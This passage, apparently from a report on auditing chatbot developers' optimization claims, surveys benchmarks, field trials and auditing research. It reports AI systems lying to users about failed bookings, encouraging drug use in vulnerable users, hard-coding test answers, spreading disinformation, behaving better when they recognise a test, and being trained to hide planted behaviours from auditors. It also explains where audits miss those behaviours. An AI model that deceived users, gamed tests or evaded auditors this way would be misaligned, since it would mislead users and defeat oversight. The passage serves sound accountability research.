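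On average, the judges found a dark pattern in 48% of conversations. Flattery was the least common at 13%, while user retention appeared in 77%. Overall rates ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. These models are now old, and the prompts were adversarial, so the figures don't estimate how often people encounter such behaviour today.

Kran and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed brand bias on 63% of the relevant prompts and Mistral 7B on 1%. They concluded that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", but their test can't show whether anyone intended the bias. The difference could reflect deliberate training. It could also arise because the internet contains far more praise of ChatGPT than of Mistral, or because a weaker model knows less about its maker.

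Flattery can be measured by comparing models' answers with people's. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. User ratings would therefore have counted the flattery as helpfulness, as they did before the GPT-4o release in April 2025.

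### Whether models follow their published guidelines

Testers can treat a developer's guidelines as a list of predictions about how its model will behave. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed, as a minimum standard, that a model should satisfy its developer's guidelines when judged by another copy of the same model. Anthropic's model met this standard 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

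The researchers deliberately chose prompts that drew out a range of good and bad answers, so 82% isn't the rate in ordinary use. For Google, they used rules written in 2022 for a research chatbot called Sparrow, so the low score is weak evidence about Gemini.

OpenAI has since published its own test. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scored each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. With 596 prompts, the margin of error is nearly 3 percentage points, so the drop from 89% to 87% could be chance.

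*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* reports an audit in which outside researchers split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, then pressured models to break them over several turns of conversation. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The remaining failures included made-up figures with false precision, which are directly relevant to a claim of accuracy.

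GPT-4o failed 28% of OpenAI's simple, everyday prompts but broke the rules in only 11.7% of the outside audit's adversarial tests, which would be expected to produce more failures. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI counted middling answers as failures, while the audit looked for violations. A company that advertised "our model follows its guidelines 96% of the time" would have to say whose test it used. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they aren't weighted by importance or by how people use the product.

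Average compliance across hundreds of rules is also poor support for a claim about what a model is optimized for. One of OpenAI's prompts tests whether a bot told to reply with a single haiku writes only one. A model could pass every such test and still favour its owner's revenue, so a developer should report separately on the rules about flattery, honesty and commercial influence. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers should publish how closely their models follow their guidelines and how they ensure this. The dates of the guidelines and the models also matter because, as *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) points out, the Model Spec and the deployed models change on separate schedules, and outsiders don't know which version OpenAI used to train which model.

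### Field studies of what systems do to people

Some claims are about effects on users, which a tester can't measure by reading the system's answers. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues showed 806 Twitter users in February 2023 both tweets that the site's engagement-based ranking had picked for them and the latest tweets from accounts they followed. They asked the users how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

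Among political tweets, 62% of those Twitter's algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest ones. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall but did not prefer its political tweets. This is good evidence against any claim that the feed simply showed people what they wanted. It is weaker evidence about what Twitter was aiming at, because a system that rewards replies and clicks can promote anger without anyone choosing that goal. The researchers knew from outside information that the ranking was based on engagement, and couldn't have established this from the tweets alone.

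An alternative ranking, based on users' stated preferences, reduced angry and hostile tweets but may also have shown people more tweets from their own side. A company that switched to this ranking could more honestly say that it optimizes for what users want, though not necessarily for what is good for them.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomized trial of ChatGPT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. At the end, people who had used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more.

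The researchers did not assign how long people spent with the chatbot, so lonely people may simply have used it more. The trial can compare the versions people were assigned to, but because every group used a chatbot, it can't show whether ChatGPT left people better or worse off than they would have been without it. A developer that wanted to claim its product helps people "thrive" would need a trial with a no-chatbot group, and probably a much longer one.

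Even a trial with excellent results would not establish what a chatbot was optimized for, because one tuned only for return visits might still reduce loneliness and one tuned for wellbeing might increase it. Field studies are the right evidence for claims about benefits, and developers can use them to find flaws in their measure of helpfulness.

### Unrealistic prompts and models that recognise a test

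Most of these tests use prompts that researchers or other AI models wrote. Real users write differently. They make typing mistakes, change the subject and refer to things they said an hour ago. The best remedy is to start tests from real conversations. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a method in which an AI auditor takes over an existing session and writes the next messages in the user's style. Developers have plenty of such sessions, but they would need to protect users' privacy.

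Unrealistic prompts cause a further problem if the model recognises the test and behaves better as a result. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, could pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this. The audit of Anthropic's and OpenAI's guidelines could not rule out that some of the improvement between generations came from models recognising the test.

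*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) used a system whose AI judges score each scenario for realism and for signs that the model suspected a test. Adding real material doesn't always raise the realism score. One auditor model averaged 7.4 when it had a real codebase to work from and 7.8 when it didn't. The judges also miss cases where a model recognises a test but gives no sign of it.

If a company's payments never appear in the text the model reads, both halves of a paired test look the same to the model, and it has no cue that it is being tested. Tests that announce a sponsor in the system prompt lack this protection, because such an explicit conflict of interest may itself look like a test.

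### Testing the version people use

A month after the original flight study appeared, Maier and colleagues could still access only two of its 23 models. One of them, GPT-4o, recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, compared with about 71% implied by the original results. They called the model a "moving target" and suspected that OpenAI had updated it between the two studies. That is plausible, but part of the gap may come from the comparison, because the 71% figure was derived from a statistical model of a slightly different experiment.

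A tester can account for model updates by recording the exact version, keeping every answer, and rerunning a fixed set of prompts on a schedule. If the results change sharply, the earlier evidence no longer supports the claim. This works only if the developer gives each version a distinct name. The developer could also keep old versions available so auditors can check a claim against the model it described.

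Researchers also tend to test a model through a developer's programming interface, while buyers use an app with its own system prompt, memory, web search and ads. Kran and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't systematically test chatbot products because the system prompts are private. Some providers may also serve compressed versions of a model without saying so, according to research that Ahmed and colleagues cite. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* therefore treats the whole configured product as the thing to evaluate, as the law would, since buyers rely on claims about the product they get.

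Auditors can test the real product with sock-puppet accounts, but these accounts are new and lack years of chat history. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that outside auditors struggle to build representative samples. The developer can do better by testing the production system with settings sampled from its users.

### Benchmarks that measure something else

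A realistic, current test can also measure the wrong thing. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Its main concern was construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the quality it is named after. DarkBench's "user retention" score, for example, records whether a chatbot acts like a friend, but nobody checked whether this made users return.

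Judges can apply rules too literally. Most models in SpecEval scored badly on a rule about preventing imminent harm. In one case, the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR because, under the rule, they should have given only generic advice and a disclaimer. A developer that trained its model to raise this score might make the model less helpful in an emergency.

The format of a question can matter as much as its content. *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026) tested four models on decisions about opioid prescriptions after surgery. Adding two answer options to otherwise unchanged cases reduced their accuracy on dosage by an average of 21 percentage points. The drug-ad study's main experiment also used a fixed list of four drugs to choose from, so its effect might be larger or smaller for a patient who asks an open question.

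Scoring errors can be larger than the effects under study. In their first attempt at the flight experiment, Maier and colleagues gave the AI judge too little room to finish its reasoning, so it returned blanks. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% when it should have been around 65%. In another run, the judge saw the word "sponsoring" in the model's private reasoning and counted it as telling the user about the sponsorship. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study. A company could publish either result in good faith as evidence that its chatbot was honest.

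The remedy is to have people check a large enough random sample of the judge's decisions. Maier and colleagues also counted how often models promoted payday lenders to users in financial trouble, but they did this by searching the replies for certain names and phrases, so warnings were counted as promotions. They inspected 30 replies and put the error below 2%, but finding no mistakes in 30 replies is compatible with an error rate of 9.5%. To support a figure of 2%, they would have needed to read about 150 replies and find no mistakes.

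## Experiments with a known training aim

Someone testing a commercial chatbot doesn't usually know what its developer rewarded, so she can't check whether her conclusions about its aims are right. Researchers who train a model themselves choose its aim, so they can see how that aim changes the model's behaviour. A developer can learn from these results that a seemingly harmless reward might make its advertising false. Researchers can also give the model to auditors who don't know the aim and count how often the auditors discover it, which shows how much a clean audit is worth as evidence.

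### Training on user approval

An experiment five months earlier had given some reason to expect OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings in April 2025. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to win approval from users simulated by other language models. The simulated users rated its answers, and the researchers retrained it on those ratings over several rounds.

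The assistant already had safety training and mostly behaved well at first, but within a few rounds it had learned harmful habits. In one task, users asked it to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and theft in people who wanted encouragement.

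The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. The assistant learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Evidence based on averages can easily miss this. Suppose the assistant gave harmful advice to 80% of the vulnerable users (an invented figure) and to nobody else. About 98.4% of randomly sampled conversations would look fine, even though the assistant was failing most of the people who most needed good advice. A developer that claims to optimize for what is most helpful to "you" should therefore check its results separately for different kinds of users.

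The targeted version scored about the same as the original model on published tests for flattery and toxicity, so the tests didn't detect it. Adding safety data to the training improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

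Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and they acknowledged that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic. Their results show what effects training on approval can have, but not how often those effects occur in commercial products. The GPT-4o episode suggests that at least the flattery also occurs with real users.

### Training to win sales, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience. They instructed the models to stay truthful while writing sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each message, and the researchers trained the models on the version most of them preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's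 comments.

The results for text feedback are below. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
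| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

These figures are less dramatic than those in the paper's abstract, which reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Those two numbers come from different training methods. The 6.3% is how far the win rate was above 50%, and the test involved no actual sales. The 14.0% is the rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 misleading pitches to 27 in a test of 1,024 products, which could easily be chance. The increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is much too large to be chance, but Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training.

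El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of biographies. Misrepresentation still rose by an average of 18% in relative terms, and populist campaign rhetoric by 19%. Disinformation in campaign messages did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. Real people who were shown pairs of product descriptions chose the trained Llama model's description in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the training had made it more persuasive to people as well as to simulated customers. This test didn't measure whether the descriptions misled anyone.

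Rewarding sales or attention can therefore make a model less truthful even when it is instructed to be truthful. The size and even the direction of the effect vary with the model and audience, so a developer can't rely on someone else's experiment to show that its own reward is harmless. It could train two copies of its model on the same data, reward only one for return visits, and compare their answers. This would be strong evidence of what the reward does, and only the developer can produce it.

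Working backwards from a model's answers to the reward is much harder. In one case, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A model that nobody had trained to sell might invent the same detail, so one false sentence isn't enough to identify the reward. Statistical methods can sometimes recover a reward from a large number of choices.

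### How often an automated auditor finds a planted behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a large set of models for testing auditors. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. A company might want three of these from its chatbot: flattering users, steering conversations towards an emotional bond, and subtly promoting itself. Others included inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

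The researchers trained models to show each of 14 behaviours, using either conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or 40,000 fictional documents that described it. They then trained each model not to admit the behaviour when questioned, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The four combinations of training produced 56 models in total.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In every set-up it could chat with the model under test and change that model's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 it also had an extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, it submitted up to ten guesses, and another AI model counted the attempt as a success if any of them captured the planted behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts on each model in each set-up, or 896 per set-up.

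It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. With that tool, a helper model wrote the openings of many documents, such as letters and internal memos, and the model under test continued them as plain text. The success rates were 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Since the 58.0% is an average over four equal groups, the rate on the models trained on conversations must have averaged about 31%.

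The 31% is probably the better guide to a commercial assistant, because developers shape assistants in large part with conversations and ratings. The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and then received the stronger training against disclosure. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Success also depended heavily on which behaviour the model had. Flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion showed up in ordinary answers, and the agent reliably found them just by chatting. This should make claims about engagement easier to check, provided the effect appears in most conversations. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely found this by chatting, but did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the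 conversation, because the model invented users who said they worked there.

A preference for one sponsor's product could be just as hard to find if it appeared only when users asked about that kind of product. But a tester checking the claim "Ads do not influence the answers" has an advantage over the AuditBench agent, because she can look up who the advertisers are.

### Why access to the model's internals helped so little

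The document tool is a black-box tool, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools read or alter the model's internal computations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all five of their white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones, even though white-box tools offer evidence that the model's answers don't. On models trained on documents and only weakly trained against disclosure, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against disclosure, white-box tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

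One reason is that the agent often failed to use the evidence a tool gave it. For example, some models cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A white-box tool picked up internal signals related to the input and output formats of such problems, which was a good clue, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating.

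Tools could also mislead the agent. One tool pushed the model's internal state towards honesty, but models then often claimed to have faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on false leads. Its success rate with this tool was 22.3%, far below what it achieved by chatting. Several white-box tools also reported on the same 50 general questions every time, so they were less likely to reveal a behaviour that those questions didn't trigger.

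These results come from particular tools used by a fairly weak auditor, so they are a poor argument for denying auditors white-box access. A stronger auditor might have understood the clue about programming problems. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. With this white-box tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next best tool. The 59% isn't directly comparable with the 58.0% above, because the AuditBench researchers corrected an error in some of their training data and reran their experiments, probably after this comparison.

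The best AuditBench tool is also harder to use than the word "black-box" suggests. It requires making the model continue raw text, which the apps that buyers use don't allow, so an outside auditor would still need the developer's help.

### Finding behaviours without finding the aim

AuditBench tests whether an auditor can name a behaviour, but an optimization claim is often about the aim behind it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* comes closer to testing whether auditors can find that aim. Researchers taught a model about errors in the reward models that developers use in training, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model then also did other things it had learned that reward models score highly. Its hidden aim was an extreme version of an ordinary one, getting a high score. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams that audited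 the model without knowing its aim discovered it.

Shenoy and colleagues applied their add-on to a reconstruction of this model. With the add-on, the model described 16 of its 52 known behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but it never described its aim of pleasing reward models. A human auditor might have worked out the aim from those 16 findings, but an audit can produce a long and accurate list of behaviours without establishing what the developer optimized for.

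In the experiment closest to a commercial case, *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to secretly favour the soft drink Fanta. The training text never mentioned Fanta, so an inspector who read it would not have found the preference. The model recommended Fanta when drinks came up but rarely mentioned it otherwise. The researchers then ran two automated auditors, 30 times each, without telling them what the preference was. One found it in 33% of sessions and the other, the AuditBench agent, in 17%.

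To make the preference easier to find, the researchers attached a very small add-on to the original model and trained it to imitate the suspect model. The add-on was too small to copy every difference between the two, so it copied the strongest consistent difference, and Fanta began to appear in unrelated conversations. The detection rates rose to 100% and 67%. On a different model, the better auditor's rate rose from 8% to only 47%.

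This method requires the suspect model's output probabilities and a copy of the model it came from. Outsiders don't have these for ChatGPT, but OpenAI does. The test also favoured the method, because the add-on works in much the same way as the hidden instruction the researchers used to plant the preference. The method might do worse on a preference that arose from ordinary training.

### How much a clean audit proves

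Suppose there is a 10% chance that a chatbot has a hidden behaviour that contradicts its developer's claim. This starting figure is invented, since nobody knows how common such behaviours are. An auditor who would find the behaviour 58% of the time, and who never accuses an innocent model, finds nothing. The chance that the behaviour is there anyway is

$$\frac{0.1 \times (1-0.58)}{0.1 \times (1-0.58) + 0.9} \approx 4.5\%.$$

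The audit has cut the risk by a little more than half. It would have cut it by less if the auditor had performed no better than AuditBench's agent did in harder conditions.

| Type of audit | Detection rate | Remaining risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary chat, all models | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Best tool, models trained on conversations | about 31% | 7.1% |
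| Average tool, hardest models | 22.2% | 8.0% |

Even the 4.5% is optimistic, because AuditBench did not measure false alarms. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, and the researchers told the agent so and encouraged it to submit close to ten guesses. No run could end with the agent clearing a model. The 58% is therefore the chance that one of up to ten guesses was right. An auditor who had to decide whether to accuse a company would probably do worse.

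False alarms matter most when an audit reports a problem. If the auditor also wrongly flagged 30% of problem-free models (another invented figure), the risk after a clean result would be 6.3%, but only 18% of flagged models would have a problem. A regulator would need to confirm the finding with a targeted test or the company's records before relying on it.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include benign models. A person working with an automated agent identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. This is encouraging, but with only two benign models tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

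Repeating the same audit helps less than running a second, independent one, because an auditor tends to miss the same things each time. Two independent audits, each with a 58% detection rate, would reduce the risk to 1.9%. The AuditBench agent, by chatting with the models, found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but on one model it noticed a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. A second audit is therefore worth more if it uses a different method from the first.

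The right starting figure depends on the developer's records. A developer whose reward code and release decisions never used return visits can reasonably start well below 10%. If the records show that it rewarded return visits, 50% might be closer, and the best clean audit in the table would still leave a 30% risk.

Whether a remaining risk of 4.5% leaves a reasonable basis for the claim depends on how much harm a false claim would do. A developer should also be careful about advertising the audit itself. "Auditors found no hidden aims" may be literally true, but many buyers would take it to mean that there are none. The statement is also an establishment claim, so the developer would need to know how often the auditors find hidden aims of the relevant kind.

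### Do planted behaviours resemble commercial ones?

All of these calculations assume that detection rates from experiments apply to commercial products, where the actual rates could be lower. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training like theirs tends to leave clear traces inside a model. An aim that emerged from months of mixed training might be more diffuse and harder to find.

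They could also be too low. A company that rewards return visits has no obvious reason to train its chatbot to deny it, whereas every AuditBench model was trained not to disclose its planted behaviour. Some planted behaviours may also be too weak for an auditor to find. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested their own audit method on seven of the smaller models released with AuditBench. They chose models that showed their planted behaviour clearly, which suggests that the behaviour was fainter in some of the others. The main AuditBench results come from larger models, so this doesn't show that those results are wrong.

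Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that distort the test. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. On a test of chat quality, these models averaged about 86% of the original model's score. Retraining them with a gentler method, which compares good and bad answers, repaired much of the damage.

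Wang and colleagues also studied 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which found that the results of white-box tools depend strongly on how researchers trained the test model. A tool that reads a model's intermediate predictions worked better on models that had kept more of their general ability. White-box tools may therefore perform worse on test models that have lost some of that ability than on a real product. This may be less of a problem for AuditBench, since three of its retrained models kept about 95% of the original model's ability to follow instructions.

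One way around the problem is to look for behaviours that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues retrain a small part of a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, because they expect a model with a hidden tendency towards the behaviour to learn it faster. They tried this on a Qwen model known to claim occasionally that it had run code when it hadn't. Retraining 5% of a small add-on produced 64% of the effect of retraining all of it. The same test produced 0% of the full effect for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which a large search had never found in this model.

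The auditor has to name the suspected behaviour in advance. This limits a general search for problems but suits a dispute over an advertisement. If a developer claims that sponsors don't affect recommendations, the auditor knows which examples to use. However, a model might quickly learn to recommend a sponsor just because the sponsor is famous, so the auditor would need to compare the sponsor with equally famous companies that don't advertise. The researchers also haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

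A more useful test of optimization claims would train two versions of an assistant with the usual mixture of rewards, but reward only one of them for return visits. Auditors would examine both without knowing which was which. With enough pairs, researchers could measure how often auditors detect the aim that companies are most likely to deny, and how often they would wrongly accuse an honest company.

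## Inferring the training aim from behaviour

An auditor who learns that a chatbot flatters people still doesn't know what its developer rewarded. Inverse reinforcement learning is a statistical method for estimating the reward. Reinforcement learning trains a system to earn a given reward. The inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, is to find a reward that would explain a system's behaviour.

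The method suits optimization claims because it estimates how much weight a model's behaviour implies for each objective. If a developer says "We do not optimize for time spent", an auditor can check whether the estimated weight on time spent is close to zero.

### From pairs of answers to weights

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, worked out one of the fullest versions for language models. The auditor compares the trained model with a baseline, which is the same model before the training under investigation. Both models answer the same prompts. The auditor describes each answer $o$ by a list of $d$ numbers called features, $\phi_1(o)$ to $\phi_d(o)$, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

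$$R_\theta(o) = \theta_1\phi_1(o) + \theta_2\phi_2(o) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(o).$$

She wants to estimate the weights $\theta$. A positive weight suggests that training favoured the feature, and a weight of zero suggests that training was neutral towards it.

For each prompt, let $o^+$ be the trained model's answer and $o^-$ the baseline's. The auditor treats $o^+$ as the preferred answer and assumes that the probability of this preference depends on the gap in reward:

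$$P(o^+ \succ o^- \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\left(R_\theta(o^+) - R_\theta(o^-)\right)}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and the constant $\alpha$ sets how sharply preferences respond to the reward. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to fit reward models to raters' choices.

Before looking at any pairs, the auditor gives every weight a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. Bayes' rule then combines this starting distribution, $p(\theta)$, with the evidence from a set $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ pairs:

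$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(o_i^+ \succ o_i^- \mid \theta),$$

where $\propto$ means "is proportional to". Weights that predict the trained model's answers gain probability and other weights lose it, so the distribution normally narrows as evidence arrives. The auditor can then report a range for each weight instead of a single number.

### When two aims predict the same choices

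Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well, a problem known as non-identifiability. In an invented example, an auditor uses two features, helpfulness and predicted return visits, and sets $\alpha = 1$. In every pair she collects, both features rise by one unit. The reward gap is then $\theta_1 + \theta_2$, so very different sets of weights make the same prediction if they have the same sum.

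| Weights (helpfulness, return visits) | Probability of preferring an answer that is higher on both | Probability of preferring an answer that is more helpful but brings fewer return visits |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Both equally (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Return visits only (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

If the auditor starts out thinking that the three sets are equally likely, she will still think so after 10,000 pairs in which both features rise. Neither a regulator nor the developer could use those pairs to prove whether the developer rewarded return visits, so whichever of them had the burden of proof would lose.

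Pairs in which helpfulness rises by one unit and return visits fall by one unit are far more informative. If the auditor finds ten such pairs and the trained model gives the more helpful answer in nine of them, the probability of the helpfulness-only weights rises from a third to about 97%.

An auditor therefore needs cases in which the claimed aim and the suspected aim conflict, and she will usually have to look for them. Suppose a developer claims its chatbot is optimized to help users, but the auditor suspects it is optimized to keep them coming back. In ordinary conversations the same behaviour often serves both aims, because a good answer gives people a reason to return. The aims might conflict when a user needs one complete answer today but the chatbot could spread it over a week of check-ins.

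Conflicts alone aren't enough either. Weights of (3, 1) put some weight on return visits, but in a conflict they predict the more helpful answer with probability 0.88, the same as (2, 0). The auditor can rule out (3, 1) with pairs in which both features rise, where (3, 1) predicts 0.98 and (2, 0) predicts 0.88.

Real models are harder to audit because the auditor doesn't start with a list of three candidates. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, pointed out that two rewards can produce identical outputs during training but encourage very different behaviour in new situations. The conditions under which behaviour is enough to identify a reward are, in their words, a "key open question". One of them, Sonali Parbhoo, also worked on *The Alignment Auditor*, so this is not a hostile assessment.

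### Results on small models

Parbhoo's group had made an earlier attempt in *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024). They trained two small research models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

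These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers fitted the rewards to sentences already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, whereas an auditor investigating an unknown aim wouldn't know how to sort them. Their error analysis is also less favourable, showing that the smaller model's reward missed half of the toxic sentences in the test set, which implies an accuracy of about 75%.

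The experiment also produced a clear case of non-identifiability. Of the 60 rewards generated by the fitting process, eight of the good ones performed similarly but scored the sentences quite differently. Some mainly penalized toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues considered this variety a strength because people can choose the reward that suits their task, but it is a problem in an advertising dispute, where a developer could choose whichever reward supports its claim.

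Bou and colleagues designed a three-stage audit for this problem. The auditor first estimates the distribution of weights. She then checks how far to trust that estimate by adding the pairs in five batches and by testing unusual inputs. Finally, she can retrain the baseline on the inferred reward and see whether it then behaves like the trained model.

The researchers tried this on seven models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. They knew each model's true reward, which was either a toxicity classifier or a reward model for helpfulness. The results for the two Llama models are below.

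| Task | Model | Correctly picks the trained model's answer | Chance of ranking a good text above a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxicity | Llama 3.2 1B | 75.2% | 83% |
| Avoiding toxicity | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3% | 92% |
| Helpfulness | Llama 3.2 1B | 72.5% | 70% |
| Helpfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9% | 70% |

Guessing would score 50% on either measure. The larger model made toxicity easier to recover but barely improved recovery of helpfulness, which is closer to what chatbot developers advertise. Both columns also measure prediction, and in the two-feature example the wrong weights predicted most choices as well as the right ones.

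Retraining a model on the inferred reward is a harder test. When the researchers retrained the 1B model on the reward they had inferred from the first batch, it learned to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but are meaningless. When they used the rewards inferred from later batches, the model's text was coherent and its toxicity fell about as far as it had under the true reward. This is good evidence that the later rewards capture something real, but it doesn't establish that they match the reward the developer used, because a different reward that leads to the same behaviour would also pass the test.

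### How narrow the estimate really is

Bou and colleagues argued that their batches reduce non-identifiability by narrowing the range of plausible weights. They measured this range by the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution narrows. For the 1B model, it was −196 after a single round of fitting and −897 after five batches, although the two versions predicted preferences about equally well.

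The drop is smaller than it looks because it is spread over the model's 2,048 features. The typical weight's standard deviation falls by about 16%. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the pairs are processed together or in batches, so the extra narrowing must come from additional data or from approximations in the calculation.

One of those approximations matters a great deal for optimization claims because it can hide non-identifiability. The researchers used a common shortcut, estimating the spread of each weight separately and ignoring correlations between weights. An auditor might have 1,000 pairs in which helpfulness and return visits always move together, with the preferred answer higher on both 88% of the time. If each weight starts with a variance of 1, its standard deviation should still be about 0.7 at the end, since the data can't separate the two features, but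 the shortcut gives about 0.1. She would then report with great confidence that both weights are close to 1, even though the pairs fit (2, 0) and (0, 2) just as well. She can avoid this by using a few named features and calculating the correlations too.

The audit can flag unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, ranking answers by uncertainty about the reward placed a random affected answer above a random clean one 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 55% to 58% for a toxicity score. An auditor could use the uncertainty to list the kinds of question her estimate doesn't cover.

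### Newer methods and larger models

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, started from a property of the standard training objective, in which $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. For a model that maximizes this objective perfectly,

$$r(o) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_0(o)} + c,$$

where $r(o)$ is the reward for an answer, $\pi(o)$ and $\pi_0(o)$ are the probabilities that the trained and baseline models give it, and $c$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The answers that training made more likely are the ones it rewarded. If $\beta$ is 0.1, an answer whose probability doubled earned about 0.07 more than one whose probability stayed the same. Real training stops short of the maximum, so the formula is only approximate.

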